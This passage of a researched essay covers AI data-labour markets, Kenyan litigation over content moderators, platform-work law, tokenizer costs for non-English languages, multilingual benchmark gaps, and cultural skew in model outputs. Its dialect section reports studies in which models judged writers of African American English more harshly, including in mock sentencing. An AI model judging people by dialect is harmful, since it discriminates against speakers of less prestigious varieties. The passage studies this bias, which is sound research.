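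Simple labelling is even easier to automate. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) compared ChatGPT with crowd workers on sorting tweets and news articles by topic, stance and similar categories. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average, for about a thirtieth of the price. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33 to 46% of crowd workers on a summarising task had used a language model for it, though only 44 people took part.

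Companies have since cut jobs of this kind. In September 2025, xAI dismissed about 500 general annotators, a third of its team, and announced plans to hire many more specialists. In the same month, Wired reported that GlobalLogic, a contractor whose staff rated Google's AI answers, had laid off more than 200 people. Internal documents suggested that the ratings were helping to train a system to rate answers automatically.

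Spending on human data nevertheless rose as these methods spread. Surge AI had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024. Developers still need people to check whether AI judges are right, and to set problems in subjects where models make mistakes. Demand has moved towards specialists, and annotators who lost jobs in Nairobi usually can't apply for work that requires a medical degree. Large clients can also leave a contractor. Just after Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) reported that OpenAI was ending its work with the company. OpenAI said it had started winding down the work before the deal.

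Automation is welcome where the work harms the people who do it. A model can now do much of the sorting that the OpenAI teams did by hand, so fewer people need to read descriptions of child abuse. But these workers may also lose their income, since nothing obliges developers to share the savings with the people whose labels trained the early classifiers.

### Kenyan courts and unions

The main legal question in Kenya is whether Meta employed the moderators Sama had hired. In June 2023 Judge Byram Ongaya called Meta their "true employer", according to *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) by Foxglove, a British legal campaign group that backs the workers. The moderators used Meta's technology and had to meet its accuracy targets. The judge also ordered Meta to provide psychiatric care, according to DW's *Kenya*. This was an interim decision,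 and the court later found Meta not in contempt.

The case then moved slowly. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging poor working conditions* records mediation in August 2023 and a postponed ruling in February 2026. Delay hurts migrant workers most, because they may have to leave Kenya when their jobs end. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal confirmed that Kenyan courts could hear claims against Meta. About 185 moderators were seeking $1.6 billion, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. That is about 400 times the $3.9 million value of Sama's last moderation contract, so only Meta could pay even a small part of it.

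Distill Intelligence's *Latest Sama News & Updates* lists a labour-court ruling in favour of 187 former moderators, along with reports of the 2026 redundancies. Another 30 people have since sued for about $28 million, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Oversight Lab, a human rights group, called for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter rules for outsourcing.

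The reasoning in the 2023 decision could also apply to annotators, since developers usually write the labelling instructions and judge whether the work is good enough. OpenAI would have a better defence than Meta had, because it says it left targets and pay to Sama. No Kenyan court has yet decided whether an AI developer is the employer of a contractor's annotators.

Two other Kenyan rulings may help annotators more directly. On 24 July 2026 the Court of Appeal held that an employer can't use repeated short contracts to deny workers the rights of permanent staff (Kamau, 2026, *Court of Appeal Delivers Major Win for Casual Workers*). The defendant was a county government, but Sama's annotators had also worked for years on renewed contracts. Another court ruled that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements (Omelo and Nyarianya, *COTU hails landmark court ruling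 protecting outsourced workers*). Kenya's parliament has also considered a bill that could limit outsourcing firms' liability for labour abuses. Fairwork reported that 35 tech workers had challenged it in court.

Moderators in Nairobi voted to form a union in 2023, and annotators founded the Data Labelers Association in early 2025. Asia is now its secretary general. The association wants higher pay, better benefits and mental health care, and an end to strict confidentiality agreements, which make it risky for workers even to compare wages. It can publicise bad employers and sign up members, but it can only reach a collective agreement with an employer willing to negotiate, and workers at Sama will soon have no employer.

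### European and international rules

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. The law presumes that someone is an employee if the facts show that a platform directs and controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. A person must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and platforms may not use automated systems to process data about workers' emotional state. The directive covers online tasks as well as delivery and taxi work, but only when the work is done in the EU. An annotator in Warsaw can therefore use it against a platform based in California, while an annotator in Nairobi can't, even if the model is sold in Europe.

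A planned ILO convention on platform work could reach further. In June 2025 the ILO's member states, employers and unions agreed to draw up the binding convention and a non-binding recommendation, and scheduled the final negotiations for June 2026. The plans cover pay, safety, social security and automated management. The definition of platform work might exclude office staff like Sama's, although they did similar tasks to platform workers for the same clients. The convention would bind only the countries that ratify it, and the United States, home to most of the developers that buy annotation, has ratified 14 of more than 190 ILO conventions.

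## Why models work better in English

People in Kenya and the Philippines have annotated a great deal of data for language models, but the models generally work better in English than in Swahili or Tagalog. The main cause is the mix of languages in the training data.

### The languages in the training data

A little over 40% of Common Crawl is in English. Russian comes next with about 10%, and no other language has much more than 6%. These shares depend more on how much people publish online in a language than on how many people speak it. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) compiles figures for 30 languages, in which Czech has nearly twice the share of Arabic, although Arabic has about 370 million speakers and Czech about 10 million. Tagalog has roughly 80 million speakers but is still a low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text for training, because most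 of the Philippine web is in English. Fijian and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, each make up about a millionth of Common Crawl.

Developers have usually made English a much larger share of their training data than it is of the web. English made up about 93% of GPT-3's training text, and Meta reported 89.7% for Llama 2. Much of the rest of Llama 2's data was computer code or text in no identifiable language, leaving about 2% for all other languages.

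Few companies have published such a breakdown since, so Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, inferred the mix of languages in training data from the text that models generate. Pretraining teaches a model to match the frequencies in its training text, so without a prompt it should use each language about as often as that language appears in that text. They had each model generate 100,000 unprompted passages of 1,000 tokens, then ran a language detector on the results.

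| | English | Chinese | Russian | Languages outside Common Crawl's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 43.0% | 4.1% | 9.8% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 92.3% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 73.4% | 22.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 74.9% | 3.1% | 1.3% | 7.5% |

Takase and Honda checked the method on two sizes of Llama 2, and the estimated order of the languages matched Meta's published figures well, with rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80. But a rank correlation compares only the order, so it can't show whether Qwen 3's data was 73% English or 65%. The estimates also come from small versions of each model, and a model may generate more of the kind of text used late in its training. The Llama 3.1 estimate has some outside support, since Meta put multilingual text at about 8% of the training tokens for its Llama 3 models, close to the 7.7% the estimate implies.

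Other recent disclosures mostly give the number of languages. Alibaba said that it trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. Meta said that Llama 4 covered 200 languages, with ten times as much multilingual text as Llama 3. The Swiss developers of Apertus were more specific, saying that about 40% of its training data was not in English.

A small share of a huge corpus can still be a lot of text, so a low percentage doesn't by itself mean that a newer model was trained on little text in a language. If the 1.0% for Qwen 3 is about right, languages outside the top ten contributed some 360 billion tokens, more than the 300 billion on which OpenAI trained GPT-3 in total. However, those tokens are probably spread very unevenly across the languages.

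### How tokenizers favour English

Developers build the tokenizer before pretraining, usually with a method called byte-pair encoding. It starts with a vocabulary of 256 bytes, the units in which computers store text. A program finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a sample of text, joins the two into a new token and adds it to the vocabulary. In English it might join "t" and "h" early on, then "th" and "e", and later a space and "the". The program repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, about 200,000 tokens for the tokenizer that OpenAI uses in GPT-4o and the GPT-5 models.

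If most of the sample text used to build a tokenizer is English, most of its merges produce pieces of English words. An English letter also takes up only one byte, while a Cyrillic letter takes up two, and a letter in the Devanagari script of Hindi or the Ethiopic script of Amharic takes up three. If the tokenizer has no merges for the Ethiopic script, a single Amharic letter becomes three tokens.

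Ovcharov (2026), in *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, shows how several tokenizers split the Ukrainian word *vidpovidalnist* ("responsibility", here in Latin letters). Llama 3.3's tokenizer uses four tokens, vid-povid-al-nist, which roughly follow the parts of the word. DeepSeek's uses eight and Qwen 3's uses nine, several of them single letters. The Llama and DeepSeek vocabularies are about the same size, so the difference between them comes from how many of each tokenizer's merges went to Cyrillic.

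A tokenizer's vocabulary has a fixed size, so every token that helps Ukrainian takes a place from another language. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) reports a tokenizer that at first did worse than GPT-4o's on 44 languages. Tripling the amount of text in those languages in the training sample put it ahead on 33 more languages, but it lost its lead on eight others, including Greek, Korean and Polish.

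However, the first portion of non-English text in a tokenizer's training sample brings most of the benefit. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, trained small tokenizers on English and French text in different proportions. With no French in the sample, a French text needed about 1.8 times as many tokens as its English equivalent. With 25% French, the ratio fell to 1.17. Raising the share from 25% to 75% reduced the French token count by only another 2.3% and increased the English count by 3.8%.

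### Token counts on old and current tokenizers

In 2023 Petrov and colleagues found that the same text could need up to about 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Developers have since doubled the size of some vocabularies and put more languages into the samples. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, measured the results on 2,009 sentences that professionals had translated into the languages of India. The authors' company is developing a tokenizer of its own, but they tested only public ones here, and anyone can repeat the counts. The table gives the number of tokens relative to the same sentences in English:

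| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | DeepSeek V3 and V4 | Sarvam 105B (India) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 2.81 | 1.31 |
| Bengali | 5.90 | 1.72 | 2.03 | 1.21 |
| Marathi | 5.04 | 1.82 | 3.00 | 1.39 |
| Mizo | 1.96 | 1.81 | 1.95 | 1.78 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 5.58 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 6.44 | 1.81 |

OpenAI's newer tokenizer removed most of the penalty for Hindi, Bengali and Marathi, but slightly increased it for Santali, which has millions of speakers and its own script. Sarvam's figures show that the high ratios for Odia and Santali depend on the tokenizer rather than the language. Script explains only part of the problem, since Mizo uses Latin letters and still needs nearly twice as many tokens as English on every tokenizer.

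Typing Hindi in Latin letters instead of Devanagari could cut its cost by 60% with GPT-4's tokenizer, but it takes slightly more tokens with GPT-4o's.

Serval tested seven current tokenizers and found that a text in French needs 1.31 to 1.58 times as many tokens as the same text in English. Simplified Chinese needs slightly fewer tokens than English on DeepSeek's tokenizer. Khmer needs from 2.4 times as many as English on Google's Gemma 3 tokenizer to 14.3 times as many on Mistral's. Tibetan, Lao and Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, need 10 to 14 times as many on the tokenizers least efficient for them.

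African languages show a similar spread. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, counted 7.4 times as many tokens per word for Amharic as for English on OpenAI's current tokenizer, but only 2.5 times as many on Gemma 4's. Those ratios probably overstate the difference for equal content, because one Amharic word often expresses what English needs several words to say. Text in N'Ko, a West African script, needed 8.6 to 8.9 times as many tokens per word as English on ten of the eleven tokenizers. The exception was Qwen 3's, where the ratio was 6.0, even though its vocabulary is much smaller than Gemma 4's.

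A ratio also doesn't show whether a tokenizer is inefficient in every language. The one in Anthropic's current Claude models has a middling ratio of 1.45 for French, but it uses about 84,000 tokens for an English text that takes the other tokenizers 52,000 to 54,000. The price of a whole document is therefore a better basis for comparing companies than the price per token.

### What one sentence costs

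An average English sentence in Arimbur's set comes to 26.09 tokens on OpenAI's current tokenizer. The Odia translation of that sentence therefore comes to

26.09 × 5.01 = 131 tokens

In early November 2026, GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. Reading a sentence and writing one of the same length costs $11.25 per million tokens of sentence length, so a million such exchanges cost

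English: 26.09 × $11.25 = $294

Odia: 130.7 × $11.25 = $1,470

Doing the same for Marathi and Santali, and assuming that the model writes 100 tokens a second and can handle 128,000 tokens at once, gives:

| | English | Marathi | Odia | Santali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the average sentence | 26 | 47 | 131 | 358 |
| Cost of a million exchanges | $294 | $534 | $1,470 | $4,027 |
| Seconds to write ten sentences | 2.6 | 4.7 | 13 | 36 |
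| Sentences the model can handle at once | 4,900 | 2,700 | 980 | 360 |

The last row matters for anyone who wants a model to work through a contract or keep track of a long conversation. The model can fit an Odia document only about a fifth as long as an English one. Electricity use should rise with the number of tokens too, but Serval gives no figure because the increase also depends on the model's design.

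Real bills differ from this multiplication. A company's customer service bot may begin every conversation with a page of English instructions, which costs the same whatever language the customer uses and so narrows the gap. Long conversations can widen it. Google charges twice as much for Gemini 3.1 Pro's input once a request exceeds 200,000 tokens. In Serval's simulation of a growing conversation, the French version passes that length at the 29th turn and the English one at the 41st. Between those points, each French turn costs 2.8 times as much as the English one, although it has only 1.41 times as many tokens.

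The choice of model can affect cost more than the choice of language. Arimbur and colleagues calculated that an English-language support bot would cost 16 times as much on GPT-4o as on Sarvam 105B, a bigger difference than any language in their study makes on GPT-4o's tokenizer.

The evidence that models are less accurate in languages whose words are split into more tokens is mixed. *The Token Tax* (2025) reports that more tokens per word was associated with lower accuracy in 16 African languages, but the relationship was statistically significant in only about half the tests. Somide found no relationship across 15 African languages for GPT-4o. Amharic, with by far the highest token count, scored 59% on average. Wolof scored 37% with only 1.5 times as many tokens per word as English, and Swahili scored 74% with about the same ratio as Wolof. A likely explanation is that the token count depends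 mostly on the script, while accuracy depends more on how much text in the language the model was trained on. If so, a better tokenizer would reduce the cost of using a model in Wolof but do little to improve its accuracy.

### What carries over from English

Models are far better at small languages than the amount of training text in those languages would suggest. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.4 translated a Balinese sentence, although Balinese is not among the model's listed languages. A model that has learned from English text how to calculate a percentage doesn't have to learn it again in Swahili. Researchers call this cross-lingual transfer.

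Transfer seems to work because a model represents an idea in much the same way whatever the language. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found groups of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that responded to ideas such as "small" and "opposite" in English, French and Chinese. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

These shared representations lean towards English. Llama 2 passes text through dozens of layers of calculation, and researchers can work out which token it would choose if it stopped after any one of them. Wendler and colleagues did this in 2024 while the model translated single words, for example from French to Chinese. The middle layers favoured the English word, and only the layers near the end favoured the Chinese one. The team concluded that the model works with concepts that are closer to English than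 to other languages, which is a weaker claim than that it translates everything into English first.

The language a model uses internally seems to depend on its training data. Zhong and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained on a lot of Japanese text used both Japanese and English in their middle layers. Takase and Honda saw a similar pattern in test scores when they gave models school maths problems in eleven languages. Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.0% on average when it reasoned in the language of the question and 66.2% when it reasoned in English. A Japanese model, LLM-jp 3.1 13B, scored 43.7% when it reasoned in English and 49.2% in Japanese.

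Working through English can leave traces in the output. A French speaker says *je joue du violoncelle*, literally "I play of the cello", while a word-for-word copy of the English gives *je joue le violoncelle*, which is wrong. Nakai, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *I play of the cello*, assembled 5,583 pairs of this kind in English and six other languages and tested which version 39 models found more probable. Longer sentences and rarer words lower any sentence's probability, so they corrected for both:

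score = (log probability of the sentence − log probability of its words taken separately) ÷ number of tokens

A model fails on a pair if it gives the copied construction the higher score. Models failed substantially less often in English than in the other languages. English might be easier to test, so Nakai and colleagues also compared different wrong versions of the same Japanese sentences. Models failed more often on constructions copied from English than on those copied from German, Swedish, French, Portuguese or Chinese, which is good evidence of a bias towards English in particular. Some of this bias may come from clumsy human or machine translations in the training data, but the study couldn't separate out their effect.

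### Where the gap has nearly closed

The best models now do almost as well in other languages as in English on translated exams. *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, a Google DeepMind study (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 models on school maths in 11 languages and on harder exam questions in 29. The researchers consider transfer between languages nearly solved on both tests.

This progress extends to low-resource languages. *DeepSEA* (2026) tests models in Southeast Asian languages. Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, scored 99.2 on maths in English and 96.4 in the low-resource languages, and 86.5 and 86.1 on science. The drop from English was far larger for models whose parameters anyone can download.

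Some of the gap between English and other languages on older tests came from flaws in the tests. Gemma 3 27B scored 96.0% on the English version of the school maths test that Takase and Honda used, 84.4% on the Swahili version and 75.6% on the Japanese one. Japanese has vastly more text online than Swahili, so faulty questions are a likelier explanation for the low Japanese score than weaker maths ability in Japanese. Bajpai and colleagues used a later version of the test with many of the translation errors fixed.

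A more basic weakness of translated tests is that English speakers chose what to ask. MMLU, the exam behind many of them, includes sections on American history and law, so a model can do well on a Bengali version while knowing little about Bangladesh. Global-MMLU, a version in 42 languages, classed 28% of the original questions as depending on knowledge of a particular culture, usually a Western one.

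### Where it remains wide

Models do worse on tests built from local material. INCLUDE, for example, takes its questions from local exams in 44 languages. ECLeKTic, the third test in the DeepMind study, draws on Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language and asks about the same facts in eleven others. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, a downloadable model, answered only 25.4% of those translated questions correctly. The model has to recall a fact it probably read in one language while answering in another, so reasoning ability helps much less than in maths.

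Takase and Honda found the same divide in Japanese. Sarashina 2.2, a model with 3 billion parameters and a lot of Japanese in its training data, scored 68.2% on a Japanese trivia test, while Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 32 billion parameters, scored 49.9%. But on maths problems in Japanese, Qwen led by 76.0% to 60.4%.

Translation into small languages also remains much weaker. Some researchers test it by having a model translate a text from English into another language and back, then comparing the result with the original. They don't need a judge who knows the other language, but they can't tell which of the two translations caused an error. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) uses this method with chains of several languages.

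| Test | Model | English or high-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2 | 96.4 |
| Science | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 86.5 | 86.1 |
| Questions about a passage | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 87.9 | 81.7 |
| Round-trip translation | Gemini 3 Flash | 93.0 | 79.4 |
| Round-trip translation | GPT-OSS-120B | 79.0 | 27.8 |

Burkert and colleagues at the language services company RWS tested more than 50 models on round-trip translation through 29 languages. Translation quality had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl. The penalty for small languages has been shrinking with each generation of models.

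They also asked models to judge whether sentences were grammatical. Linguists had written the sentences around rules that English lacks, such as Finnish vowel harmony, which determines which vowels a suffix can have. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.36. The researchers had deliberately kept the sentences that were hardest for current models, so the score is a poor guide to how well models catch everyday errors. It does show that a model can write fluent Finnish without reliably noticing mistakes in it. Most of the models' errors were in accepting ungrammatical sentences, so people who use them to check their writing may be left with mistakes.

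*OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tests models as agents on longer tasks, in English and ten other languages. Claude Opus 4.7's success rate on the first attempt was 14.0 points lower outside English. The gap was 9.1 points for succeeding at least once in three attempts, and 17.5 points for succeeding all three times. The model could often do the tasks in other languages, but less reliably. Some of the gap may be due to errors in translating the tasks.

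### Whether larger models help most

Bender and colleagues argued that ever larger English models did little for people who speak other languages. Defenders of scale reply that a very large model trained mostly on English may serve a Swahili speaker better than a small model trained on the limited Swahili text available. If so, limiting model size would hurt speakers of low-resource languages most.

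I think the reply is largely right about reasoning. Takase and Honda found that scores on translated maths and exam questions in Japanese rose with the total computing used in training, whatever the language of the training text. Maths scores in Southeast Asian languages are far higher than people would have expected in 2021.

Whether scale improves transfer itself is harder to tell, because a better model improves in every language at once. Bajpai and colleagues dealt with this by asking each question ten times in English (or, for ECLeKTic, in the language of the original article) and ten times in each other language. They then fitted a line:

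success rate in other languages = m × success rate in the original language

An m of 1 would mean perfect transfer. On the exam questions, m rose from 0.58 for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to 0.77 for the 27-billion-parameter one. The ordinary gap between English and other languages grew over the same range, from 2.7 points to 6.4, because the smallest model could hardly answer anything in English either. Transfer therefore improved with size, though more slowly than the raw scores suggest. On the ECLeKTic facts, GPT-OSS-120B answered more questions than the 20-billion-parameter version, but m stayed at about 0.82 for both.

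The ceiling on test scores also partly explains the claim that low-resource languages gain most. A model that already scores 99% in English can gain at most one more point there, so larger gains are only possible in other languages.

Model size matters much less for grammar and local knowledge. Nakai and colleagues found hardly any link between a model's size and its preference for native constructions, while models trained with more emphasis on a language did better in it. In Takase and Honda's study, scores on Japanese culture rose with the amount of computing used to train on Japanese text, and extra English training didn't seem to help. In the round-trip translation test, Google's Gemma 4 31B averaged 74.2, while GPT-OSS-120B, which has almost four times as many parameters, averaged 49.3. The comparison slightly favours Gemma, because GPT-OSS uses only about 5 billion of its parameters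 for each token.

The logarithmic pattern in Burkert's results suggests that adding a small amount of text could help models in languages with little data. If the pattern holds within a language as well as between languages, ten times as much Fijian text would improve a model's Fijian about as much as ten times as much German text would improve its German. Fijian would still make up only a hundred-thousandth of the corpus, but it would be difficult to find that much Fijian text.

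## Dialects, cultures and viewpoints in what models write

Models don't serve all English speakers equally well either, since most of their English training text is in a standard variety and much of it is American. Critics make three claims about the results, often without distinguishing them: that models treat speakers of some dialects worse, that their answers fit some cultures better than others, and that using them makes people's writing more alike. Any of these could be true without the others. To test the claim about dialect, researchers need texts that differ in dialect but not in meaning. To test the claim about culture, they need good surveys of what people in different countries think, and model answers stable enough to compare with them. To test the claim about writing, they need experiments that randomly assign who gets AI help, because people who choose to use it may already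 write differently.

### Judging people by their dialect

Linguists test prejudice with the matched-guise technique, in which people hear the same message in two dialects and rate the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted it for language models. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet starts "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation has "I am" for "I be". The researchers put each version into a prompt such as "A person who says ... tends to be" and compared the probabilities that the model gave to possible next words:

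association = average of log (probability after the African American version ÷ probability after the standard version)

A positive number means that the model links the word more with African American English. The prompt never mentions race.

Researchers tested 12 versions of five models. GPT-4 linked African American English most strongly with the words "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named African Americans, it linked them with words such as "passionate", "intelligent" and "brilliant". On average, the associations with the dialect were more negative than any recorded among Americans in experiments since 1933.

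The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote standard English. They chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of convicted murderers who wrote African American English and 22.8% of those who wrote standard English. Courts don't decide cases on one tweet, so these percentages show an association and don't predict real sentences. Hofmann and colleagues found that single grammatical features, such as the "be" in the example, were enough to trigger the stereotypes, so the models were not just marking down informal writing.

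Most of those 12 versions are now very old. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek V3 and one of OpenAI's small GPT-4 models rate the same tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. All three generally gave the standard versions better scores. The gaps were mostly small to moderate, and were largest for how articulate a tweet was. When a model saw both versions together, the gaps usually grew, by 52% on average for DeepSeek. This is worrying for hiring, where an employer may ask a model to rank applicants against each other. Some low scores for "sophistication" may only reflect a tweet's informality, though low scores for intelligence are harder to justify that way.

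Naming the dialect in the prompt often made the gaps larger. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contradicting the earlier work, but I'm not sure it does, because Hofmann's team named a race rather than a dialect. Developers may have trained models to be careful about race but not about dialect.

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, added two Nigerian varieties and asked ten downloadable models to judge people as tenants, neighbours and roommates. Compared with standard American English, negative adjectives were about 17% more likely after African American English and 13% more likely after Nigerian Pidgin, but 15% less likely after standard Nigerian English. Since Pidgin and standard Nigerian English are both spoken by Nigerians, the prestige of a variety seems to matter as well as who speaks it.

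These effects were only modestly larger than those of a trivial change, such as whether the person likes red or blue. Pidgin also made "loud" and "quiet" more likely by almost the same amount, which looks more like confusion than a stereotype. A language model had written the Nigerian sentences, though two native speakers checked them. The repeats are therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect Hofmann found than for its size.

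Dialect also affects the replies people get. Abdullah and Orji describe a 2024 study by Fleisig and colleagues, who prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with messages from native speakers of ten varieties of English. The models mostly replied in standard American English, and native speakers found the replies to less prestigious varieties more stereotyping and condescending. Newer models still overwhelmingly answer African American English in the mainstream variety, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026).

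Many users may want a reply in the standard dialect, and imitating a user's dialect has its own risks. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when models write African American English, they tend to fill it with stereotypes about Black people's upbringing, written in an extremely positive tone.

### How American English becomes the default

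American and British English differ in ways that are easy to count, so researchers can track a preference for one over the other through each stage of making a model. Nayeem and Rafiei found American spellings in about three quarters of cases in web corpora. They also examined 21 public post-training datasets and found that all of them favoured American forms, which made up 76% of cases overall.

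The tokenizers mostly favoured American English too. GPT-4o's tokenizer uses 16% more tokens for British vocabulary than for the American equivalents, and 4.5% more for British spellings. StableLM 2 comes from a British company, but its tokenizer's vocabulary came from GPT-4's. When two sentences differed only in the regional form and had the same number of tokens, all ten models tested gave the British version a lower probability on average.

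The researchers then asked models for 50-word answers to factual questions, first in English and then in British English. A program labelled each answer by comparing its phrases with those in American and British books:

| Model | Developer's country | Answers labelled American | When asked for British English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | US | 79% | 45% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | US | 76% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V3 | China | 75% | 42% |
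| Mistral Small | France | 74% | 48% |
| StableLM 2 | UK | 74% | 70% |

In a test on news, the program labelled about 10% of BBC articles as American, so its mistakes probably explain some of the last column, but not most of it.

The same program labelled 72 to 80% of the text in six training corpora as American. By this measure, the models roughly reproduce the balance of their training text without exaggerating it. They can still change how an individual writes. India, Nigeria and Australia mostly follow British conventions, and a writer there who would almost always have used British forms gets an American draft from a model about three times out of four.

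### Comparing model answers with surveys

The World Values Survey asks people in dozens of countries the same questions about religion, family, politics and morals. Researchers put these questions to a model and measure how close its answers are to each country's. Suppose 80% of people in country A and 30% in country B agree with a statement, and the model agrees in 90% of attempts. A simple measure is

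similarity = 1 − |model's share agreeing − country's share agreeing|

which gives 0.9 for country A and 0.4 for country B. Studies average over many questions and use more elaborate formulas when there are several possible answers. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), for instance, puts 101 questions to four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for 13 combinations of language and country.

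In the best-known study, Tao and colleagues compared five of OpenAI's GPT models with national surveys in 2024. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that all five gave answers closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling GPT-4 and its successors to answer like a person from a particular country brought their answers closer to the survey answers for 71 to 81% of countries. Much of the skew is therefore a default that a user can change, though the instruction did not help for the remaining countries.

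In 2023, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic asked one of the company's models 2,556 survey questions. Its answers were most like those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Translating a question into another language didn't reliably make the answers more like those of that language's speakers.

The main objection is that models may not have stable opinions to measure. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell showed that answers changed a good deal with the format of the question. A model that resembled a country on some issues did not necessarily resemble it on others, and instructions to adopt a culture's viewpoint had erratic effects. Röttger and colleagues found in 2024 that models often answered a political test differently when forced to pick an option than when allowed to give open-ended answers. Comparing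 a model with a country's average answer also hides disagreement among its people, which a model that gives the same answer every time can't represent.

I think this objection rules out precise rankings of countries and any claim that a model holds a set of values the way a person does. It weakens the broad finding less, because teams using different questions have repeatedly found that models' answers resemble those of people in rich Western countries. But few people ask a chatbot to fill in a survey, so it matters more whether the skew appears in ordinary writing.

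### Writing with AI suggestions

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) describes an experiment with 60 Indians and 58 Americans. Each wrote in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and then wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Randomly chosen participants got autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The model always suggested pizza or sushi first for the food, and Christmas first for the festival. Its text made up about 53% of the Indians' essays and 42% of the Americans'.

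The researchers converted each essay into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content and style, and measured how similar the embeddings were. The average similarity between Indian and American essays was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. To see which group's writing had changed, they compared essays one group wrote with suggestions to essays the other wrote without them. With suggestions, the Indians' writing moved 0.22 standard deviations towards the Americans' unaided writing, and the Americans' writing moved 0.12 standard deviations towards the Indians'.

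A classifier correctly identified the writer's country for 90.6% of texts written without AI suggestions and 83.5% of those written with them. For the emails, which had no mentions of festivals or food to reveal the writer's country, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, compared with 55% for guessing "Indian" every time. Indians writing about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while an essay written with suggestions mentioned lights, sweets and "joyous celebrations".

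The experiment was small, and the evidence that suggestions changed people's choices is weak. An Indian public figure was the choice of 54% of the 24 Indians who wrote without suggestions and 44% of the 36 who wrote with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The similarity scores also come from thousands of pairs of essays by the same few dozen people, so the statistical tests overstate how certain the results are. On the other hand, Indians who take jobs on an international crowdwork site probably know American culture better than most Indians, so the measured effect could be too small.

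Doshi and Hauser (2024) found a similar result in a larger experiment on short stories. Readers rated stories higher when the writer had seen ideas from a model, but those stories were more alike. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, reanalysed the 293 stories with three different embedding models. Under all three, stories by writers who had seen one AI idea were 0.29 to 0.50 standard deviations more alike.

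Using models from different companies may not restore variety in people's writing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites several studies in which people's styles converged even when the models came from different developers. In its own tests, text revised by a model sometimes argued for entirely different conclusions.

It's much less clear that writing in general has become more uniform. Liu had earlier reported that conservatives' comments on Reddit became more alike after ChatGPT appeared, but Liu and Shu's reanalysis traced most of this to the length of the comments. Under the earlier study's measure, longer texts look more similar whatever they are about, and replacing every comment with a random one of the same length reproduced 81% of the supposed effect. Answers on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, had grown longer, which misleadingly made them look more alike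 too. After correcting for length, they found no convergence on either site following ChatGPT's appearance. Agarwal's essays were all of similar length, so this problem should hardly affect them.

So AI suggestions make their users' writing more alike, at least on short tasks. Researchers can't tell from two websites whether this has happened across a society, particularly because much AI-assisted writing is in emails, essays and reports they never see.

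### When models train on their own output

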